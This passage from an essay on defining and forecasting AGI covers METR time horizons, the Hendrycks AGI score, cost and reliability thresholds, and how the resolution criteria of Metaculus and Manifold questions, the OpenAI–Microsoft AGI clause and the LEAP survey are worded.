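| 80% | Spring 2031 |
| 90% | Early 2033 |
| 95% | Summer 2034 |
| 99% | Spring 2037 |
| 99.9% | Spring 2040 |

Moving from 50% to 90% of the tasks takes five years, and moving from 99% to 99.9% takes another three, even though that last step adds fewer than one task in a hundred. A strict definition therefore depends almost entirely on a few unusual tasks, which may be a poor guide to the rest of the work.

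The date for a high threshold also depends on how spread out the dates for individual tasks are. If the standard deviation were six years instead of four, AI would still do half of the tasks by the start of 2028, but it would not reach 99% until the end of 2041. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the typical task and still give dates almost five years apart for "nearly all tasks". Real distributions may have longer tails, because customers or the law may reserve some tasks for people indefinitely.

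### Average or minimum across fields

As in the SuperGPQA example, an average can hide weak results in some fields. The scheme mentioned earlier that compares AI with a well-educated adult comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results.

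| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

By August 2026 the project's website had added no scores for later models, so the totals are badly out of date, but they still illustrate how the rule works. The total rose by 30 percentage points in the 29 months between the two models' releases. At that rate, it would reach 90% in spring 2028 and 100% in early 2029. But the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero, and unless it rises, the total cannot pass 90%.

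Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth. The obvious criticism is that speed, which includes reaction time and moving a pointer, counts as much as mathematics or reasoning. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5's score would rise to 74% with no change in its abilities. The weights don't affect when a system reaches AGI on this definition, because AGI means a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every ability. But they matter a great deal if a forecasting question uses a lower threshold, such as 80%.

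A stricter approach judges a system by its weakest ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard because that standard requires parity across the whole profile of abilities. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a rule of this type, which scores each family of abilities by its worst test result and requires a pass in every family. The rule is a sensible way to check whether any ability is missing, but it is a poor measure of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a lowest score of zero, so the rule would have shown no improvement between 2023 and 2025.

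The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, is a compromise that falls sharply when any score is very low. GPT-4 had full marks in four areas of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives it an ordinary average of 80 and a geometric mean of 6.3. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so the 6.3 comes from replacing the zero with 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would give about 40. A forecaster shouldn't have to predict the effect of such an arbitrary choice. It would be simpler to require an average of at least 90% and at least 70% in every ability.

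Even a perfect score on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure wouldn't show that AI could replace graduates. They say they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they leave out specialised professional know-how.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, combines success rate and task length in one measure, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure using 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a certain type of file from four names, took people a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours.

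METR first paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fitted a curve for each AI:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. This horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025.

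The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on its web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

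This matters if a question allows several attempts. If the AI had a 50% chance on every task, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance on each task in the mixed group, the figure is about 63%, because retrying doesn't help with tasks the AI can't do.

### Choosing a success rate

A 50% success rate seems far too low for professional work. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, an AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of 96 minutes. On the same fitted curve, its 90% horizon would be about 38 minutes and its 99% horizon a little over two minutes.

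The last figure is a guess about a part of the curve that nobody has measured. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Other plausible curves give different answers. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considers whether an agent might be equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. The AI with the eight-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of seven minutes instead of two. The two curves agree at 50%, so it is hard to tell from data collected around that level which is right at 99%.

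The gap between the time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability also varies between models. METR initially estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% reliability and 27 minutes for 80%, a factor of almost 11. A new model can therefore set a record at 50% without setting one at 80%.

It would be unfair to require a 99% success rate from AI without checking how often people succeed. Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 human attempts on the two harder sets of tasks, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. Some people presumably gave up on tasks they could have finished, and employees can ask colleagues for help. Still, a 50% success rate on these tasks may not be far below that of a competent person new to the project. A question writer could require the AI to succeed at least as often as the human group.

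### Defining AGI by task length

Ngo had already suggested defining AGI by task length. A system is a "*t*-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts given time *t*. A one-minute AGI would answer questions about a short text or justify an opinion. A one-hour AGI would write short articles and give legal opinions. A one-day AGI would review scientific papers and negotiate business deals. A one-month AGI would found companies and make new scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI would beat people at almost everything.

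Defining levels avoids the need for a single date on which AI becomes "general", but each level is still demanding. METR's measure requires an AI to succeed half the time on software tasks, while Ngo's definition requires it to outperform most experts across most kinds of mental work. Kwa and colleagues say that their forecasts of a one-month horizon on software are not forecasts of a one-month AGI.

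Readers of Ngo's essay questioned whether time is the right scale. One pointed out that years of earlier thinking let the physicist Edward Witten give one-second answers about string theory that no AI of 2023 could match. The same reader compared summarising a 10,000-page book with inventing a new type of laser sensor. Each might take a person a month, but the reader expected AI to manage the summary fairly soon and thought inventing the sensor would need new algorithms. Ngo replied that a really good summary also requires building up new ideas, and predicted that AI would become able to do different one-month tasks closer together in time than people expected.

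### How longer tasks delay the date

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it will be *h* × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months. Suppose a question writer makes the required length *r* times longer. Setting 2^(*m*/*d*) equal to *r* gives the delay:

*m* = *d* × log₂(*r*)

Raising the requirement from an eight-hour day to a 167-hour working month makes the required task length about 21 times longer, which takes 4.4 doublings. This delays the forecast date by about 18 months if horizons double every four months, and by about 31 months if they double every seven.

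The same formula works for any change that is equivalent to requiring longer tasks. For example, requiring 80% success instead of 50% has the same effect as requiring a 50% horizon about five times longer.

| Change to the requirement | Factor | Delay if *d* = 4 months | Delay if *d* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours to 167 hours | 21 | 18 months | 31 months |
| 50% success to 80% | 5 | 9 months | 16 months |
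| 50% success to 99%, on METR's type of curve | about 200 | 31 months | 54 months |
| A month of working hours to a month of calendar hours (730) | 4.4 | 9 months | 15 months |

When factors are multiplied together, their delays add up, so moving from eight hours at 50% reliability to 167 hours at 80% would take about 27 months at the faster rate and 47 at the slower one. The last row shows why the units need to be defined, since "a one-month task" could mean either 167 or 730 hours of effort.

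The doubling time is therefore as important as the requirement, and it has changed. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) estimated 196 days after switching to a larger set of tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

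METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest doubling time is about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A rough check supports the faster rate. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours takes 4.4 doublings, and the two models came about 17 months apart, so each doubling took just under four months.

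Kwa and colleagues' central forecast for a 167-hour horizon was mid-2029, or about 2027 if the faster trend of 2024–2025 continued. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach 167 hours in spring 2027. Requiring an 80% success rate would delay this to about the beginning of 2028. If progress slowed to one doubling every seven months, AI would reach 167 hours in late 2027, or in early 2029 with the 80% requirement.

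### Where the extrapolation becomes unreliable

Long tasks are hard to measure because paying several people to spend weeks on them is expensive. The task set METR introduced in January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, progress from the lower limit to the upper would take more than 14 months. METR added much longer tasks in November, but many of their lengths are also estimates.

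Errors in the human completion times affect the horizon more than its doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast date by almost five months at *d* = 4. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores when it calculates a task's length, raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

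The formula also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This supports using the formula for tasks above half an hour, but they had little data on tasks longer than a day.

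Whose time METR measures also matters, because its contractors were new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. AI's results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If a question requires "tasks that take an experienced employee eight hours", the equivalent METR task could be 40 to 144 hours long. At *d* = 4 that would move the forecast date 9 to 17 months later, and a careless question writer might not notice that the two requirements were different.

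Cotra suggests that the formula's dates for very long projects may be too late, because a project that takes years consists mostly of smaller pieces, whereas a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people. Once AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might manage much larger projects by dividing up the work. Cotra doubts this will work completely, since splitting a six-month project into clean pieces could itself take two months.

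Outside software, the dates may be much too early. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, although the fields it has studied show similar exponential trends. A field where the horizon was 100 times shorter would be 6.6 doublings behind, or 27 months if the horizon doubles every four months (*d* = 4). Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on "messy" tasks, such as those with no clear feedback, than on tidy tasks of the same length.

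METR's November tests included some work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No one knows yet how many doublings of the software horizon would fix this, if any number would.

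Naam (2026) claims the largest gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that 80% horizons there were 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates extrapolated from METR's results. If the real-work and extrapolated horizons both doubled every four months, real work would lag by 20 or 21 months. But Naam also argues that the horizon on OpenAI's real work is growing more slowly, in which case the lag would keep increasing.

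Those ratios warrant some caution, because Naam compares company data with an estimate derived from a separate index, not with METR's own measurements. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil. If 15% were, an AI would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The direction of the gap is still believable, because models do much worse on messy work.

### Setting a cost limit

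Ngo's definition doesn't limit how much computing the AI may use. Ngo expects that once AI can do a task at all, it will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. Even if that's true, that share could still cost more than a graduate's salary.

Suppose an AI system can write a legal memo for $8,000, and a lawyer charges $1,000. Requiring the AI to cost no more than the lawyer delays the forecast date by 18 months if the cost of the same performance halves every six months, or by nine months if it halves every three. The formula is the same as for task length, with the halving time in place of the doubling time. For some work there would be no delay, since Claude Opus 5.5's attempts on TasteVal already cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

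The cost limit should include the cost of checking the AI's work. If an AI writes a memo for $50, a lawyer's review costs $200, and half of the memos are good enough, the firm pays an average of $500 for each usable memo. Raising the success rate to 80% would lower that to about $313, while making the AI free without improving its success rate would lower it only to $400.

A success rate and a cost limit can partly replace each other. If a forecasting question requires AI to produce accepted work for less than a professional charges, counting the cost of checking and failed attempts, it may not need a separate reliability condition. It would need one if a checker could approve a bad memo that costs the client millions.

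### Meeting several conditions at once

Most strict definitions combine several of these requirements, and the AI has to meet all of them. Suppose there are four conditions, covering percentile, breadth, reliability and cost. In this invented example, a forecaster's median date for each one is the start of 2028, with a standard deviation of four years. (The four years now measure the forecaster's uncertainty about a single date, not the spread between tasks.)

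If the conditions are independent, the chance that AI meets all four by the start of 2028 is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. For the joint chance to reach 50%, each condition needs a chance of 0.5^(1/4), or 84%. A normal distribution reaches 84% one standard deviation after its median, so the joint median is the start of 2032. Adding three conditions that are no harder than the first therefore delays the date by four years. With ten independent conditions, such as a pass in each of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, the delay would be six years.

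In practice the conditions are correlated, like the tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, which makes the delay shorter.

| Correlation between the four dates | Joint median | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of 2032 | 4.0 years |
| 0.5 | Late 2030 | 2.9 years |
| 0.8 | Late 2029 | 1.8 years |
| 0.9 | Spring 2029 | 1.3 years |
| 1 | Start of 2028 | None |

The delay is roughly proportional to the square root of one minus the correlation, so even a correlation of 0.8 leaves almost half the delay expected with no correlation. A forecaster who assumes that the conditions all reflect the same underlying progress, and so gives the date for only one of them, will usually be too early.

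The calculation changes if one condition is clearly harder than the others. Suppose the median date is still 2028 for three of the four conditions, but the start of 2035 for reliability. If the dates are independent and have the same standard deviation, the median date for meeting all four is the middle of 2035. The three easier conditions add only six months, so a forecaster should spend most of their time on reliability and could ignore the others without being far wrong.

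## Writing the rule that decides the question

Metaculus's two questions about general AI each set four conditions, and a single system has to meet all four. By late 2026 AI models had met some and could probably have met others, but both questions were still open, in large part because of how they were worded.

### The weaker question

Anthony, the Metaculus user who wrote the parity question, also wrote *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its four tasks are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The table paraphrases them from an early copy, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020).

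| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type" used to award the Loebner Silver Prize | Arguable |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Very probably met |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics (a score of 600 in 2016), working from images of the pages | Met, unless an old limit on training data applies |
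| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Not shown |

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the management professor Ethan Mollick counted the first three as met, by GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4 respectively. His count is a little generous.

The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest, last held in 2019. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that to win silver, a program had to convince judges that the human was the AI. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4.5 did this 73% of the time, but the judges were students and paid online participants who had five minutes. Metaculus's administrators pointed out that Loebner judges used to ask trick questions, which suggests a tougher test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this condition was the hardest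 of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. Now that the contest has ended, someone else has to decide what "of the type" means.

To answer a Winograd question, the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. The test's designers hoped that statistics from large collections of text wouldn't be enough to solve it, but OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that statistical methods did far better than anyone expected. GPT-3 is probably the wrong model to credit with solving the test, since it scored about 78% on Winogrande, the version that Anthony gives as an example, and GPT-4 scored 87.5%. The best models of 2026 would almost certainly score above 90%, although developers now have little reason to report results on such an old test.

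GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the threshold. But the early copy of the question also requires the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT papers, and some later quotations omit this limit. If the limit still applied, hardly any model could be shown to comply, because practice papers are all over the internet and developers rarely publish their training data.

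The remaining condition is the game, in which the player collects keys, opens doors and avoids traps in a pyramid of 24 rooms. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player can finish the first level after visiting only 15 rooms, so finishing it doesn't necessarily meet the condition. Programs designed for exploration can find every room but take too long. *TopoExplore* (2026) compared two of them over 50 runs each. They reached the last room in 60% and 62% of runs, and the successful runs took a median of 43 million and 42 million frames. At 60 frames a second, the 100-hour limit is 21.6 million frames, about half of what each program needed.

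Forecasters once expected this part to be easy. When Anthony's *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) closed to forecasts in August 2018, the estimate was June 2019.

A general model from late 2026 might well manage it, given how quickly GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Somebody has to pay for the attempt, though, and 100 hours of play would cost $7,200 if the model looked at the screen twice a second and each look cost one cent. An AI company could easily afford that, but it would gain almost nothing from announcing that its model had explored a game from 1984.

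### The stronger question

Matthew Barnett, who bet against Caplan on university examinations, opened the stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in August 2020. Its tasks only have to be possible for "at least some humans". The conditions below follow Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a copy of the Metaculus page saved on 26 February 2026, except for the coding condition, which comes from an older copy on Manifold.

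| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Not shown |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions | Not shown |
| Average at least 90% across the subjects in MMLU | Met |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark with its first answer | Probably within reach, but not shown |

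The MMLU condition used to require at least 75% in every subject as well, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces that older wording. This floor makes the question depend on the worst answer key among the 57 subjects. If 30 of the 100 answers in one subject's key were wrong, a perfect candidate would score 70% there and fail. Removing the floor was sensible, but the Manifold market's text still includes it, even though the market is supposed to resolve by the same criteria as Metaculus.

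On APPS, an answer counts as correct only if the program passes every test for that problem. Models have become far better at programming since Barnett chose the benchmark, but their developers now prefer to report results on harder, newer benchmarks. A developer could probably find out in an afternoon whether its model meets this condition.

The model car is a much bigger obstacle. General models have recently become far better at controlling robots. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not get a robot dog to do a set of tasks, and people working with the model needed 181 minutes. By May 2026 Opus 4.7, working alone, finished all but one of the tasks in under ten minutes (Import AI, 2026). *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) also gave language models control of other bodies, including a robotic arm and a simulated humanoid. None of this involved fitting small parts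 together in the right order for hours. The wording includes "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so a system can't fail merely because its developer did not give it robotic hands. But a demonstration needs them, so even a very capable language model will leave the question open if it has no access to a robot.

The Turing test is hard to judge because nobody has run a well-known one of the required type. Metaculus's administrators decide whether a test was well designed. A single success is enough, even though the criterion uses the word "reliably".

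### One system, and a test that somebody runs

Both questions require a "single unified software system". Anthony and Barnett say it should be able to discuss what it is doing, for instance by explaining an answer or naming objects while it plays the game or builds the car. They wanted to exclude a bundle of specialist programs, each built for one of the four tasks. Mollick's count can't resolve even the weaker question, even if every entry is right, because it combines results from three models, and a single successor to one of them would have to meet all the conditions itself.

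The definition is harder to apply now than in 2020 because a model can write programs, call other models and run copies of itself. Suppose a model plays Montezuma's Revenge by writing its own exploration program and letting it run for 90 hours. The program does only one task, but the model built it and can explain it, so it seems fair to call the two one system. If an engineer had supplied the program, the arrangement would look more like a bundle of separate systems, but the rules don't cover who has to build the tools.

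A question that depends on an old or neglected test can resolve long after the ability exists. If a model can already do a task and there is a 25% chance each year that somebody tests it, the median wait for a result is 2.4 years, on top of any delay from needing four conditions at once. A forecaster who ignored this wait would predict too early a date, even with perfect knowledge of AI.

Metaculus's backdating can shorten the recorded delay. The resolution date is the first day a publicly available report describes the system "and its capabilities". A company could release a model in September 2026, and a hobbyist could show in March 2028 that it can explore all 24 rooms. The question would then resolve to 2026 if the launch announcement counts as describing the model's capabilities, or to 2028 if the description has to mention the game.

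Both questions can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that it meets the criteria, so the system doesn't have to demonstrate that it can play the game or build the car. OpenAI or Google could try to settle the weaker question with such a statement. If people disputed it, Anthony and two AI experts of Anthony's choice would decide by majority vote. Barnett's question allows a similar committee to declare the conditions met without a developer's statement or a demonstration.

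### Who decides

A published benchmark score is the easiest way to decide a question, since anyone can look it up, but whoever runs the benchmark can change the set-up or stop testing new models, as Vals AI did with GPQA Diamond. Unclear date requirements also cause disputes. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued over whether a gold-medal score on the 2024 papers would count for a model built after the 2024 contest. Stating in the rule when the model had to exist would have prevented the argument.

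A commissioned test gives the question writer control over the tasks, the marking and the timetable, but somebody has to organise it. If that might not happen, the question needs a fallback. The Manifold copy of the parity question falls back on its author's estimate of whether an existing system could do the job. *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, also on Manifold, does the same, but it at least defines "could" as possible with four months of one engineer's time.

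Named judges can deal with cases that nobody foresaw, and forecasters can study the judges' past opinions. Judges should have no stake in the answer. The person who will resolve Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* also bets in that market, and promises to explain the reasoning, hear objections and hand over the final decision if necessary, but it would be simpler not to bet. To help keep judges impartial, a writer who wants an expert committee should name its members at the start. Anthony and Barnett can choose two of the three voters after a dispute has begun, when those experts may already have taken sides in public.

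Leaving the decision to an unnamed group of experts is worse. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement by "industry experts" without saying who they were or how many had to agree. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying people in the industry are biased.

A company's announcement has a clear date and author, but the company chooses when to make it and what the words mean. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. A question that resolved when OpenAI "announces AGI" would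 have had forecasters arguing over whether Brockman's remark counted. The remark couldn't resolve either Metaculus question, because it didn't address their conditions.

### The contract that stopped depending on AGI

The contract Brockman mentioned is the best example of people with a lot of money at stake trying to write such a rule. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. A later agreement reportedly used the $100 billion profit test described earlier.

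In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. Requiring outside verification was a sensible response, but the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI could have delayed the decision indefinitely by not declaring it. The announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel or what evidence its members would need.

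The deal put a backstop date on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 the companies switched to calendar dates alone, which left the panel with nothing to decide. OpenAI (2026) said that its revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence, no longer exclusive, would run through 2032.

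This also affected people who weren't party to the contract. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* let traders bet on whether OpenAI would announce AGI "in the manner legally relevant for its agreement with Microsoft". That option once traded at 24%. After April no announcement could meet that condition, and the wording leaves unclear whether the option should then resolve to no or be voided. A question that relies on another organisation's contract, website or prize needs a rule for what happens if that source disappears.

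### Barnett's revised Turing test

Barnett later wrote a new Metaculus question that drops the car and the benchmarks and defines the Turing test much more carefully. The AI must talk to the judges for at least two consecutive hours. The judges and the people competing with the AI to seem human must have an expert understanding of current AI and its weaknesses, and must try in good faith to make the AI fail. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors.

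This is a big improvement on "reliably pass", because it is clear what has to be counted. But the test can take any format, and the number of human competitors strongly affects the AI's chance of passing. Suppose there are five judges and the AI is indistinguishable from a person. With one human competitor, each judge has a 50% chance of preferring the AI, and it needs three of the five, so it passes half the time. With five competitors, 20% is one person, so each judge only has to rank the AI above at least one of them. The chance of that is five in six, and the AI passes 96% of the time.

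Weaker systems can also pass. With five human competitors, an AI passes even if half of the judges correctly identify it, although random guessing would identify it only one time in six. Passing could therefore mean that a machine is indistinguishable from people or only that it is fairly hard to spot, depending on how many volunteers the organiser recruits. Fixing the number of competitors would solve this. Barnett's wording also leaves it to somebody else to hold the test, and Metaculus's administrators still have to judge whether the participants were expert enough and followed the rules.

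Another question comparing people with machines ended without an answer when Metaculus annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?* By then, 185 people had forecast it, with a median of August 2032. "Better than humans" can mean better than the average member, the combined community forecast or the best professionals, and on easy questions or hard ones. Metaculus now compares AI systems with selected top forecasters on the same questions over the same period. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the professionals won in all four quarterly tournaments and were still ahead in May. A forecaster can object to that choice of opponents, but the narrower comparison does produce a result.

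### Predicting an opinion

Some events are too broad for any test, so a question writer may decide to ask a panel of experts afterwards what happened. Forecasters are then predicting what the panel will think, which is different from estimating the probability of the event. In 2025 a research group confused the two.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 forecasters with strong records and 1,400 members of the public. One of its first surveys described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid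 scenario was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

An invented forecaster shows why the two differ. She thinks there is a 40% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her expected share is

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%.

If the institute reported her answer as a probability, it would overstate her belief by eight points. A colleague who puts the chance at only 10%, but expects 75% of the panel to pick the right answer, whichever it is, would give 30%, three times his real estimate.

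The best answer even depends on the scoring. The institute scores answers by squared error, so our forecaster should give her average forecast, 48%. If it used absolute error, she should give her median, 20%, because she thinks the low share is more likely than not. Probably few people worked this out during a survey. The question's description ran to three and a half pages, and at least one experienced forecaster later admitted misreading it.

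Critics pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report by early December. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixed the description of the result, but nobody can tell how many people answered a different question from the one asked.

The institute chose this design partly because a direct question about whether progress will be "rapid" can't be scored. People may still disagree in 2030, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, who works on the project, also argued that it is useful to hear what a stubborn expert thinks their colleagues will conclude. Both are fair reasons to ask about the panel, but the survey could have asked about the event too. If it had asked for each person's own probability first, and then for the share of votes they expected each scenario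 to get, the institute could have scored the second answer and still reported the first correctly.

Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the "slow" one had AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and respondents had no slower option. The institute replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too. That is logically correct, but calling the scenario "slow" may still have encouraged people to expect more progress. Readers also evidently understood the scenario very differently, since some respondents thought it had already happened, while one critic put its chance of happening by 2030 below one in 1,000.

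### Whether the marker has to be measurable

Some people who forecast AI to plan their own work prefer a vague threshold. They want to know how long they have before AI could take over if its goals were wrong, make half of all workers permanently unemployable, or double the pace of technological progress. If they instead forecast something precise, such as when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, they must also forecast how that date relates to the one they care about. A 99% threshold also draws attention to the last 1% of jobs, which hardly matter to someone asking how soon to finish a safety project.

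The usual reply is that vague thresholds fail just when people need them. AI takeover, mass unemployment and faster technological progress could arrive many years apart, and each is hard to recognise. People could easily spend years arguing over whether AI *could* take over, as they already do over whether AGI has arrived. Sarma and colleagues also describe the argument that specific milestones make critics say which step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that a story can be implausible even if each step in it is plausible.

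Forecasters can also use scoring to measure how wrong they were. For *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster made ten predictions, two in each of five areas. One was about a task that the forecaster thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and the other was about a harder task with about a 20% chance. The easier video game prediction was that AI would play Pokémon or a similar game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training or elaborate supporting software. By August there was enough evidence to assess all ten predictions, which would have been impossible for a prediction as vague as AI becoming "civilisation-changing".

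The measurable event may not be the one that matters. Forecasters then also have to predict how the first will affect the second, and it is better to write that prediction down. Someone planning university places could ask when AI will match graduate trainees on a set of professional assignments, and then ask, "If that happens in 2030, how many fewer graduates will firms in those professions hire in 2033 than in 2026?" If AI matches the trainees on time and hiring doesn't change, the planner will know that the prediction about hiring was wrong.

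### A draft question

A forecasting question about graduate work should use a test that has an organiser and a budget. Suppose a university sets 200 assignments that take a trainee 20 hours on average. At $50 an hour, the trainees cost $200,000. If three experts each spend an hour reviewing the trainee's version of every assignment and another hour reviewing the AI's, at $150 an hour, they add $180,000. The total of $380,000 is too much to expect from volunteers, but a research funder could afford it. The trainees should work without AI, because otherwise the standard would rise with every new model.

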